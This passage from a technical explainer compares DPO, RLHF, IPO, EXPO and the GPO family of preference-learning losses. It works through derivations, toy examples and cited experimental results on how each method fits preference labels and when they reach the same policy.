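r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β [ log( π_r(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_r(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ].

The expression in square brackets is the margin, m: the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues put βm in place of the reward difference in the reward-model loss and train the policy π directly:

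L_DPO = −E[ log σ( βm ) ].

The implicit reward is β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). In the first section's example, the reference gave A and B a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards were log 4 and 0, and the optimal policy at β = 1 gave A a probability of 0.8. The implicit rewards are then log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. Both are lower than the original rewards by log Z = 0.92, so their difference is still log 4.

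Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution excludes no reward if the reference gives every response a positive probability and the policy can be any distribution. Among all the rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward, the one for which Z(x) = 1.

### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the DPO loss is

−β E[ σ(−βm) ( ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ) ].

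A training step follows the negative of this gradient, so it pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response and pushes down that of the rejected one. The weight σ(−βm) is the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the label being wrong. It equals one half for every pair at the start, when the policy and the reference are identical. It is 0.2 when the implicit rewards favor the preferred response at 4 to 1, and 0.8 when they favor the rejected response by as much. (The paper's appendix prints the two terms inside the sigmoid in the opposite order, which would give the most weight to pairs already ranked correctly. The version in its main text is the right one.)

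If a fraction p of raters prefer A to B, the gradient updates in the two directions cancel when σ(βm) = p, where m here is the margin of A over B. DPO can therefore settle at an 80 percent preference for A without driving B's probability to zero. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without the weight on each example's gradient.

The weight on a pair depends on how much the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have changed relative to the reference, not on which response is more probable. A pair whose rejected response is a thousand times likelier than the preferred one still starts with a weight of one half. With a small β, the weight falls slowly. At β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, it reaches 0.1 only when those odds have grown by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. Small changes at hundreds of tokens can multiply to a factor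 this large because the odds are between whole responses.

### When the two methods share an optimum

RLHF and DPO end at the same policy if they use the same labels, reference and β, every stage of training reaches its exact optimum, and three further conditions hold.

The first condition is that the labels must determine finite scores that are unique up to a constant for each prompt. If the scores are otherwise unrestricted, this means that however we divide a prompt's responses into two groups, each group must have at least one recorded win over the other. A dataset with one labeled pair per prompt fails this condition because the best-fitting score gap is infinite for both methods, so the result depends on when training stops.

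The reference policy must also give every response a positive probability, because otherwise some log-ratios are undefined.

Finally, the rewards that the reward model can express must match those that the policy can express implicitly, up to a constant for each prompt. Unrestricted networks always meet this condition. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that RLHF and DPO also perform equally well when the networks have matching limits, even if neither can express the true reward.

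RLHF and DPO still learn the same imperfect score when the Bradley–Terry model is false and no score fits the raters' preferences. For them to reach the policy that is best for the raters' actual reward, the Bradley–Terry model must hold, labels must be unlimited, the reward model must be able to express the true reward, and the policy network must be able to express the optimal policy. Under those conditions, the two networks no longer need matching limits on what they can express.

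### Limited policies and limited reward models

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) constructs a small example in which the policy network is too limited. One prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and labels are unlimited. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy is uniform (θ = 0).

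Relative to C, the true rewards of A and B are 1 and 2, but their implicit rewards are βθ and −βθ. The policy cannot express the true rewards, because whenever it puts one of A and B above C, it puts the other below. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, of the rewards the policy can express, DPO selects the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by the number of times each pair appears in the data.

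Suppose almost every comparison is between A and C. DPO then fits that pair and sets βθ = 1. At β = 1, the policy produces A, the second-best response, 67 percent of the time and B, the best, 9 percent of the time. The expected reward falls from 2.00 under the reference policy to 1.85.

RLHF avoids this with the same policy and the same data. Its unrestricted reward model learns all three scores, even if some pairs are rare. The best θ in the policy step is then about −1, which gives B a probability of 66 percent and an expected reward of 2.42. With an accurate reward model, exact RLHF can never lower the expected reward below that of the reference policy. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so any policy that does better on the penalized objective must have at least as much expected reward.

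DPO can fail on less lopsided data than the paper's. Solving for θ with other pair counts shows that, for any β, DPO moves in the wrong direction once A–C comparisons are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds. With equal counts, which independent draws from the uniform reference would produce, DPO gives B a probability of 48 percent and reaches an expected reward of 2.17, a smaller improvement over the reference than RLHF's.

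Earlier theory attributed some DPO failures to poor coverage, meaning that the reference policy rarely produces responses that the tuned policy might favor. Here the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, so DPO can fail even when coverage is good.

With the same three responses, suppose instead that the reward model is the limited network. It can give A and B only opposite scores relative to C, while the policy can be any distribution. RLHF then learns the wrong reward and finds the optimal policy for it, while DPO finds the right policy. The table gives each case at β = 1, with nearly all comparisons between A and C.

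| Limited network | RLHF: probability of B | RLHF: expected reward | DPO: probability of B | DPO: expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.67 | 2.58 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| Policy only | 0.66 | 2.42 | 0.09 | 1.85 |
| Reward model only | 0.09 | 1.85 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| Both, in the same way | 0.09 | 1.85 | 0.09 | 1.85 |

Shi and colleagues prove the general version, measuring performance by true reward minus the KL penalty. With unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the policy is limited, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF if only the reward model is. When both are limited in different ways, either method can do better. They also show that online DPO, which samples new pairs during training, does not always improve on offline DPO. With a limited policy, it can still do worse than RLHF, even when its sampling scheme is designed to approximate RLHF's objective. But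 when the policy and reward model are limited in the same way, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO because the new pairs change which imperfect policy it learns.

They tested these predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, but lost when only the reward model was limited. It also lost when both were limited, a result they attribute to an especially weak reward model. In the runs with a strong reward model, RLHF trained directly on the harmlessness model later used to score its outputs, which is a better reward signal than any developer has in practice.

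Shi and colleagues cite as further support a result of Rafailov and colleagues, in which DPO beat PPO at writing positive movie reviews when PPO's learned reward model was small and briefly trained. A weak reward model cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat PPO runs that used the true reward in the same experiment. PPO probably stopped short of the optimum in those runs, and the theory, which assumes exact training, makes no prediction for that case.

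### Correcting DPO's reward

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, based on the observation that the best limited policy depends on only part of the reward. In their example, a small change in θ moves probability between A and B and leaves C almost unchanged, so near the reference the best θ depends only on the reward gap between A and B. The comparisons between A and C that distorted DPO's result don't affect the best θ.

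AuxDPO adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. The offsets may take any values that would not change RLHF's solution near the reference. In the example, A and B must receive equal offsets. Adding 1.5 to both lets implicit rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 match the true rewards of 1 and 2, and the fit gives βθ = −0.5 regardless of how often each pair appears. This agrees with RLHF when β is large. At β = 1, where the approximation is rougher, AuxDPO gives B a probability of 51 percent, compared with 66 percent under RLHF.

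For a real model, a penalty enforces the restriction on the offsets approximately. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The untuned model answered 25.4 percent correctly. Training with DPO raised this to 27.1 percent, with IPO to 31.7 percent and with AuxDPO to 39.3 percent. When they trained on pairs built from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6 percent and AuxDPO 52.0 percent. The tests did not include RLHF, so they are evidence that the offsets help, but not that they recover RLHF's solution.

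It is also unclear how closely a large language model resembles a one-parameter policy. A network with billions of parameters can usually fit a finite set of labeled pairs almost perfectly, without trading off one pair against another. Its limits matter more for responses outside the dataset, whose probabilities shift as a side effect of the fit.

### Why the policy may be harder to fit

Shi and colleagues explain why the policy may cause problems more often than the reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy must spread the same information over a series of token choices, and the right probability for an early token depends on what the reference model tends to write after it.

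A simple reward can require a complicated policy. Suppose a response consists of an opening word followed by a sentence that may or may not cite a source. Raters care only about the citation, which has a reward of log 4. The reference policy cites a source 90 percent of the time after the opening "According" and 10 percent of the time after "Probably". A reward model only has to detect citations, but at β = 1 the optimal policy must also raise the odds of "According" against "Probably" by a factor of (0.9 × 4 + 0.1) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9), or about 2.8.

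Complexity also affects how many comparisons training needs. Shi and colleagues analyze a task with two-token responses in which each token has d numerical features and only k of the first token's features affect the reward. Given n comparisons, a reward-model estimator that assumes at most k relevant features has a squared error of order k log d / n. In DPO, many features are relevant because the policy's target for the first token combines the reward with the reference model's probabilities. They prove that when n is at least of order d², no estimator of the DPO model can achieve a squared error below order d/n.

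The size of this advantage depends on how few features matter. Shi and colleagues cite a study of a pretrained reward model in which 4.2 to 7.5 percent of the features were enough. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B. If d is 4,096 and k is 4.2 to 7.5 percent of d, then d is only 1.6 to 2.9 times k log d, before constants.

The estimator that achieves the better rate also has to search over sets of features, which is impractical when there are many. A faster estimator has a proven error bound of order √(k log d / n), but this is larger than d/n in the range where DPO's lower bound applies, so the theorem doesn't establish that the faster estimator has an advantage over DPO. Ordinary RLHF uses neither estimator.

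Their experiment with ordinary training is therefore more useful evidence. They trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, once as a reward model and once with DPO, and compared how well the two judged responses. The reward model did better than the DPO model as the number of comparisons fell, on both safety and overall quality labels.

### The case against implicit rewards

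*Explicit Preference Optimization* argues that methods built on implicit rewards behave badly even with unlimited data and unrestricted networks. Its ideal policy matches raters' preferences, so that if 80 percent of raters prefer A to B, the policy produces A four times as often as B. Suppose the reference policy already does this on some prompts but does poorly on others. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, any loss that depends only on the margin, as the DPO and IPO losses do, will move the policy away from the ideal on the good prompts if it improves the policy on the poor ones.

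Suppose A is preferred 80 percent of the time and the reference policy already chooses A with 80 percent probability, or odds of 4 to 1. At β = 1, DPO multiplies those odds by another 4, raising the probability of A to 94 percent, while IPO raises it to 84 percent. As β approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 100 percent under both methods.

RLHF also gives A 94 percent here, because the KL-regularized objective applies the reward on top of the reference policy. This part of the argument therefore applies to the objective that RLHF and DPO share, not to learning the reward implicitly. Whether the result is a defect depends on the prompt. If 80 percent of raters recognize the correct answer to a factual question, a policy that always gives that answer serves users better. For a request with several good answers, matching the raters' proportions preserves useful variety.

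Another objection in the paper is specific to implicit rewards. The derivation of DPO assumes that training can reach any policy, but developers limit training by stopping early, shrinking the weights toward zero and applying other constraints. In RLHF, constraining the policy doesn't change the learned reward, but in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so the same constraints apply to the reward and weaken the link to RLHF's objective. Gopalan and colleagues found the same difficulty with limited networks, whereas here it comes from the training procedure.

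The paper's alternative, EXPO, has two versions that do without an implicit reward. One minimizes

E[ log( 1 + π(y_l|x) / π(y_w|x) ) ] + λ KL( π_ref || π ),

where λ sets the strength of regularization. The first term is the DPO loss with β = 1 and the reference removed, and by itself it has the matching policy as its optimum. The second is a KL divergence with the two policies in the opposite order, which training can estimate from the reference's samples. The other version defines the policy's own preference for y_w as π(y_w|x) / ( π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x) ) and fits it, by squared error, to a weighted average of the reference's preference and the label. If the reference and the raters both favor A at 80 percent, the target is 80 percent whatever the weights, so a good reference stays as it is.

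In toy problems with three responses per prompt, EXPO preserved a good reference policy while improving a bad one, and DPO and IPO did not. Both versions of EXPO also had higher win rates than DPO and IPO with Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on movie reviews, as judged by GPT-4. No one knows the ideal policy for those datasets, so the higher win rates can't be attributed to better preservation. EXPO also changes the direction of the KL divergence or the shape of the loss.

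The log-ratio is less sensitive to response length than raw probability is, an advantage that the toy problems don't test. As written, EXPO's losses compare the raw probabilities of whole responses, which depend heavily on length. Twenty extra tokens with an average probability of one half make a response about a million times less likely. For two good answers of different lengths, the policy's "preference" is then close to 0 or 1 because of length, not quality. The log-ratio removes much of this effect by dividing by the reference probability, since the longer answer is improbable under the reference too.

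### Costs, and scoring new responses

DPO's practical advantage is that its loss needs only four numbers for each preference pair, the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the reference model. Developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once before training and then remove that model from memory.

| | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | Reward model, then policy and value function | Policy |
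| Networks in memory during policy training | Policy, reference, reward model, value function | Policy and reference, or policy alone |
| Responses sampled during training | One or more per prompt in every batch | None |
| Main settings to tune | β, clip range, learning rates for three networks, sampling and batch sizes | β, learning rate, number of passes over the data |
| Reward for a new response | One run of the reward model | One run each of the policy and the reference |

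DPO saves memory by dropping RLHF's reward model and value function, so the saving depends on their size. If they are as large as the policy and reference model, DPO halves the number of stored parameters. For the largest InstructGPT, the policy and reference model together had 350 billion parameters, while the reward model and value function had only 12 billion, so dropping them would have saved about 3 percent. Avoiding sampling during training would have saved more, since PPO generated 256,000 responses one token at a time.

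PPO also needs the value function, or a substitute, to keep its updates from being too noisy. Rafailov and colleagues connect this to the term β log Z(x), which is constant for each prompt. Rewards that vary widely from prompt to prompt make the gradient estimates erratic unless PPO subtracts the typical reward for each prompt. In DPO, this term cancels out of the loss.

In return, RLHF produces a reward model that can be used separately from the policy. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts, then scored 256,000 new responses, many of them unlike any the labelers had ranked. Ouyang and colleagues also used it to choose among versions of their fine-tuned model and to select checkpoints of two competing models.

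An implicit reward can also score new responses, but training on those scores at the same β would not change the policy that defines the reward, because that policy already maximizes the KL-regularized objective for that reward. Further improvement requires new labels or a different judge.

DPO's implicit reward model may also score responses outside the training data less accurately than a separate one. Besides their own small experiment, Shi and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, in which DPO learned the reward less well than a separate reward model did. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues trained a DPO policy to summarize Reddit posts, and it kept its lead over PPO when they tested both on news articles. That experiment doesn't settle the question because it measured how well the policies wrote, and a policy can write good summaries without reliably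 scoring those of other models.

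## The loss: logistic and squared fits to preference labels

The derivation of DPO replaces the reward gap between two responses with β times the margin, βm, and then fits βm to the labels with a logistic loss. The replacement works equally well with other losses. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to put DPO, IPO and several other methods into one family, GPO, in which training minimizes

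E[ f(βm) ]

for some function f. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest loss is the optimal KL-regularized policy for whichever reward r minimizes E[ f( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]. Choosing f therefore means choosing how to estimate a reward from the labels.

### Six loss functions

Fitting preference labels is a binary classification problem, in which the model predicts which of two responses the rater picked. The most direct loss would count wrong predictions, but the count doesn't change when the policy changes slightly, so it has no useful gradient. Statisticians instead use losses that slope downward at a margin of zero. Every margin is zero when the policy equals the reference, so this slope ensures that training begins by raising the margins.

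The table lists the six functions that Tang and colleagues compare, with z = βm. A pair raises z where the slope is negative and lowers it where the slope is positive, and the steeper the slope, the larger the change.

| Loss | f(z) | Method | Slope at z = −4 | At 0 | At 2 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | −0.98 | −0.5 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | −10 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
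| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | None | −54.6 | −1 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | None | −10 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^z)² | None | −0.03 | −0.25 | −0.03 | −0.001 |

The logistic slope is negative at every margin, so DPO training on a pair keeps widening its margin, though by less with each step. The hinge slope is zero above z = 1, so a pair stops affecting training once its margin passes 1. The squared loss has its minimum at z = 1, so training pulls larger margins back down. These slopes also affect how closely each loss keeps the policy to the reference (see the next section).

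The losses differ as much on pairs that the policy ranks badly. Under the squared loss, the push grows in proportion to the error, so a single mislabeled pair can outweigh several correct ones. The logistic push never exceeds 1. The Savage loss almost ignores a pair that is very wrong, which is why statisticians use it when they expect bad labels. (Tang and colleagues describe all six functions as convex, but the Savage loss is not, because it flattens out on both sides.)

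The hinge row captures only part of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), a 2023 method that also trains on good responses by ordinary imitation. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that SLiC's ranking term leaves out the reference policy.

### What each loss estimates

Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer A to B and labels for this pair are unlimited. The fitted value of z minimizes p f(z) + (1 − p) f(−z), which gives the following results.

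| Loss | Fitted z | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Savage | Log-odds | 0.41 | 1.39 | 4.60 | Infinite |
| Exponential | Half the log-odds | 0.20 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Infinite |
| Squared | 2p − 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | 2p − 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 1 or more |
| Hinge | 1 if p is above one half | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

A model trained with the hinge loss learns which response the majority prefers but not how large the majority is. With the logistic or squared loss, it also learns the size of the majority, measured on a different scale for each loss.

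With more than two responses, the fitted gaps must all come from one score per response. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds already have this form, and the logistic loss recovers the Bradley–Terry score up to a constant. The squared loss needs no assumption about how raters choose. When both responses in a pair are independent draws from μ, setting its derivative with respect to the score r(y) to zero gives

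r(y) − Σ_y' μ(y') r(y') = Σ_y' μ(y') [ 2p(y ≻ y') − 1 ],

so r(y) is twice the win rate of y plus a constant. Tang and colleagues give the same result without the factor of two, but the factor matters when comparing values of β.

### Deriving the IPO loss

Azar and colleagues arrived at the squared loss from the opposite direction, by starting with the win rate as the reward and looking for a loss whose minimum is the optimal policy. Write w(y) for the win rate of y against μ. As in the derivation of DPO, β times the margin between two responses equals their reward gap at the optimal policy, so

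m(y, y') = [ w(y) − w(y') ] / β,

where m(y, y') is the log-ratio of y minus that of y'. There is one such equation for each pair of responses, and the optimal policy satisfies all of them. Azar and colleagues combine them into a single least-squares problem:

minimize E[ ( m(y, y') − [ w(y) − w(y') ] / β )² ], with y and y' drawn independently from μ.

The loss is zero at the optimal policy. "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" proves that it has no other minimum if μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses and the policy is confined to those responses. The loss is quadratic in the policy's logits (the numbers that a softmax turns into probabilities), and it is flat only when the same constant is added to every logit, which leaves the policy unchanged. The condition on μ is necessary. If μ produces only y1 and y2 while the reference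 can also produce y3, the loss determines the ratio between the probabilities of y1 and y2 but does not constrain the probability of y3.

Nobody knows the win rates, so the second step replaces them with labels. Let I(y, y') be 1 if the sampled rater prefers y and 0 otherwise. The new loss is

E[ ( m(y, y') − I(y, y')/β )² ].

The two losses differ only by a constant when averaged over all pairs, even though the average label can differ from the win-rate gap for an individual pair. For example, if A and B are the only responses, equally common under μ, and 80 percent of raters prefer A, the win-rate gap is 0.3 but the average label is 0.8.

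To see this, expand both squares. The terms in m² are identical, and the terms without m don't depend on the policy, so only the cross-terms matter. Write u(y) for the log-ratio of y, so that m(y, y') = u(y) − u(y'). With labels, the cross-term is

E[ m I ] = E[ u(y) w(y) ] − E[ u(y') (1 − w(y')) ] = E[ u(y) (2w(y) − 1) ].

For a fixed y, the average label over opponents is its win rate w(y). For a fixed y', the average label is the chance that y' loses, 1 − w(y'). The last step renames y' as y, since both come from μ. With true win rates, the cross-term is

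E[ (u(y) − u(y')) (w(y) − w(y')) ] = 2E[ u(y) w(y) ] − 2E[ u(y) ] E[ w(y) ].

Two independent draws from μ beat each other equally often, so the average win rate is one half. This expression therefore also equals E[ u(y) (2w(y) − 1) ].

The symmetry fails if the two responses come from different sources. If a dataset always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, the labels can no longer substitute for win rates against a single μ.

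Finally, each record supplies two terms. Read in one order, the pair has the label 1 and the target 1/β. In the other order it has the label 0 and the target 0. Their average is

½ [ (m − 1/β)² + m² ] = ( m − 1/(2β) )² + 1/(4β²),

where m is again the margin of the preferred response over the rejected one. Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss:

L_IPO = E[ ( m − 1/(2β) )² ].

The target is the same for every record, but the fit reflects the strength of a preference when a pair has many labels. If 8 of 10 raters prefer A, eight terms pull the margin of A over B toward 1/(2β) and two pull it toward −1/(2β). The average of these ten targets is 0.3/β, which is A's win rate minus one half, divided by β.

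Published versions of this loss differ in scale and target margin. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes it as (βm − 1/2)², which multiplies the original loss by β² and leaves the target margin unchanged. GPO's version, (βm − 1)², has a target margin of 1/β, twice as large. At β = 0.1, reaching the original target multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e^5, or about 148, and reaching GPO's multiplies them by e^10, or about 22,000. To reproduce an IPO run in GPO's form, developers need to double β.

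The constant target also simplifies the mathematics. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) adapt IPO to protect the worst-served group of raters in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They consider a language model in which only the last layer is trainable and the reference is uniform, so the margin is a linear function of the parameters θ. Without the group weights that they add, IPO then becomes ordinary least squares, with the solution

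θ = (1/(2β)) (SᵀS)⁻¹ Sᵀ**1**,

where each row of S is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors and **1** is a column of ones. Doubling β halves every parameter. In this special case, β controls how strongly the policy favors some responses over others but never changes their order.

### When every label agrees

The two losses differ most when all the labels for a pair agree. If the reference is uniform over two responses, A and B, and every label favors A, the DPO loss, log(1 + e^(−βm)), keeps falling as the margin m grows and has no minimum. The IPO loss has its minimum at m = 1/(2β), which gives the same policy as the win-rate reward did for truly unanimous raters.

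| β | DPO: probability of A in the limit | IPO: probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 |

Azar and colleagues conclude that DPO's regularization disappears in this case. Their conclusion applies to the limit of training, and a finite run may stop well before it. At β = 10, the weight on a pair has fallen to about 1 percent of its initial value by the time A's probability reaches 62 percent. Plain gradient descent moves slowly after that, so a large β does restrain DPO in practice, but the result then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

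The labels collected for a pair can be unanimous even when raters disagree. If 80 percent of raters prefer A, three labels all favor A 51 percent of the time, and five do so 33 percent of the time. A single label is always unanimous, and it favors B one time in five. Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets either use one rater per pair or release only the aggregated verdict. On such data, DPO's best fit to each pair in isolation is an infinite margin, whereas fitting the true 80 percent preference would give 1.39/β. IPO's target of 0.5/β also exceeds the 0.3/β it would have under the true win rates, but by a limited amount.

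The problem is smaller for a language model because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. Conflicting labels on similar prompts therefore partly cancel out, much as they would if one pair were labeled several times. This effect weakens if the network is large enough to memorize individual pairs and training passes over them repeatedly.

For a reward model trained on the same labels, the optimal reward gap is also infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids the consequences because developers regularize the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. Its reward gaps stay finite, so the KL penalty in the policy step can still keep the policy close to the reference. If the learned gap is 3, which corresponds to a 95 percent preference for A, the exact RLHF policy produces A 95 percent of the time at β = 1 and 57 percent at β = 10.

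DPO would reach the same policies if training stopped at βm = 3, so a second network is not a safeguard in itself. The argument assumes that developers stop training reward models earlier, or regularize them more, than they do with DPO. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, since its experiments train only DPO and IPO.

### Three labels on three responses

Azar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a policy that chooses among three responses, a, b and c. Their dataset D1 contains one label for each pair: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. The policy is a softmax over three numbers, and the reference is uniform. They trained the policy with each loss for 18,000 steps of Adam and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. At every β they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always produces a. IPO stayed closer to the reference as β increased.

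We can calculate IPO's answer by hand. At β = 1 the target margin is 1/2, so the log-ratios u minimize

(u_a − u_b − ½)² + (u_b − u_c − ½)² + (u_a − u_c − ½)².

No policy can meet all three targets, because the first two would make the margin of a over c equal to 1. The best compromise has u_a − u_b = u_b − u_c = 1/3, which makes the probabilities of a, b and c proportional to e^(1/3), 1 and e^(−1/3), or about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. The win rates against a uniform μ lead to the same policy, because they are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6 when a response counts as tying itself, and so are also 1/3 apart. For other values of β the gap in log-ratios is 1/(3β), so the probability of a is 0.96 at β = 0.1 and 0.34 at β = 10.

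DPO's answer is reasonable if every rater would rank the responses this way, but three labels are weak evidence of that. Suppose raters have no preference and each label is a coin flip. Six of the eight possible outcomes are still consistent rankings like D1. In those cases, DPO's loss favors a policy that always gives the top-ranked response, even though it came first by chance. IPO at β = 1 raises that response's probability only from 33 to 45 percent. The other two outcomes are cycles, for which both losses leave the policy at the reference.

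DPO also drives the probability of c to zero, since c never wins. Azar and colleagues expect this effect to be more common in real data than a single response taking over. When there are many possible responses and few labels, most rejected responses appear only once, so they have no recorded win. They argue that the policy should stay close to the reference when there is so little evidence.

Tang and colleagues repeated the D1 experiment with all six losses. At β = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses led to a policy that always produces a, while the squared, truncated quadratic and hinge losses did not. β follows GPO's convention here, so the squared loss has a target margin of 1, and its optimum gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. The hinge loss falls to zero once a leads b by 1 and b leads c by 1, which puts the probability of a at about 0.67. The outcome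 therefore depends on whether the loss's slope reaches zero at a finite margin, which can also happen with losses that aren't squared.

Preferences are rarely unanimous outside such examples, and Tang and colleagues expect the logistic loss to behave reasonably when preferences are mixed. In their summarization experiments, they tuned β for each of the six losses and found that all six performed about equally well.

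### One target for every pair

IPO guards against extreme margins by using the same target for every labeled pair. If 51 percent of raters prefer the winner in one pair and 99 percent do in another, many labels at β = 0.1 give average targets of 0.1 and 4.9, as they should. With only one label per pair, the loss pushes both pairs toward a margin of 5, which multiplies the odds of the labeled winner by 148. If the first pair's rater had preferred the other response, the loss would have pushed just as hard in the opposite direction.

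No loss can recover the strength of a preference from one label, and DPO also gives both pairs the same weight at the start. Later in training, the margins of the two pairs can diverge under DPO if similar examples support one label and contradict the other. They can also diverge under the squared loss, but with a target of 5, it penalizes a margin of 8 on the clear pair as heavily as a margin of 2. If the rejected response in that pair is dangerous, pulling the margin back from 8 to 5 has no obvious benefit for users. The truncated quadratic loss gives the same fit as the squared loss when preferences are mixed, and it doesn't pull back margins that exceed the target.

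### References that favor the rejected response

A policy can also meet a fixed target margin and still favor the rejected response, because the margin measures change from the reference. Suppose the reference is 1,000 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one. At β = 0.1, a policy that meets IPO's target exactly multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 148, so it still produces the rejected response almost seven times as often as the preferred one.

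Chen and colleagues study this effect using ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Ranking accuracy differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, which only requires a positive margin. In the example above, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly but the policy does not.

They prove that a policy with zero IPO loss misranks every pair on which the reference favors the rejected response by more than a factor of e^(1/(2β)). This factor is 148 at β = 0.1 and 1.65 at β = 1. They suggest a larger target for pairs on which the reference is badly wrong, which could correct the ranking. But the resulting policy would no longer be the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, which is designed to give weight to the reference.

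DPO sets no fixed limit on the margin, but its loss is a poor guide to the ranking. Let c be the log of the reference's odds of the rejected response against the preferred one. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss is at most log(1 + e^(−βc)). At the start of training, the loss on every pair is 0.69. If the reference gives the rejected response 1,000 times the probability of the preferred one and β is 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.41 before the policy ranks the pair correctly. With the same β and a c of 50, it must fall to 0.007. Length alone can make c that large if the rejected response is about 70 tokens shorter.

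Chen and colleagues then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the model correctly ranked fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the reference had misranked when validation loss was lowest. Training had reduced the loss mainly by widening margins on pairs the reference already ranked correctly. Many more rankings flipped, but only after the model had begun to overfit.

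They also measured ranking accuracy in publicly available models and found it was below 60 percent on most common preference datasets. On pairs from AlpacaFarm, each judged by four raters, four preference-tuned models ranked 40 to 42 percent correctly. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised accuracy to 53 or 54 percent, so length explains part of the poor result. They calculate that perfect training on those pairs would usually give an accuracy above 90 percent.

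That comparison exaggerates how far the training methods fall short. The ideal figure assumes that a model has trained on the test pairs, which these models may not have done. It also treats a unanimous vote of four raters as odds of about 1,000 to 1, although four raters would all choose A 41 percent of the time if only 80 percent of the population preferred it. The HH-RLHF experiment is better evidence because it follows the pairs the model trained on.

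A model with low ranking accuracy isn't necessarily worse to use, because it may rarely produce either response in a labeled pair. Chen and colleagues do not recommend the metric as a measure of quality. During DPO training of Pythia, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own responses, as judged by GPT-4, both rose at first. Later the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy and test loss were still improving.

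### Margin-shifted losses

Mohri and Zhong (2026) make a stronger case for target margins in *Mind the Gap*. They conclude that a low preference loss does not guarantee correct rankings when the model is a neural network that scores some pairs of responses almost identically whatever its parameters, as may happen with near-synonyms. If all the data consist of one such pair, a model that gives both responses a score of zero fails to rank them, yet its loss is almost as low as the network can achieve.

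Their remedy is to subtract a positive offset γ, which they call a margin, before applying the loss. Training then minimizes f(βm − γ), and a misranked pair has a loss of at least f(−γ). Dividing the average loss by f(−γ) therefore gives an upper bound on the share of misranked pairs.

The offset does not solve the problem in Mohri and Zhong's own example. If the network can barely separate the two responses, every available model has a loss close to f(−γ), and the bound is close to 100 percent. Their negative theorem also covers shifted losses, since a shifted loss is still continuous and non-increasing. They also prove that, for a finite dataset with consistent labels and a network that can scale its outputs without limit, driving the logistic loss toward zero produces correct rankings without an offset. Their claim that an offset is necessary is stronger than their theorems support.

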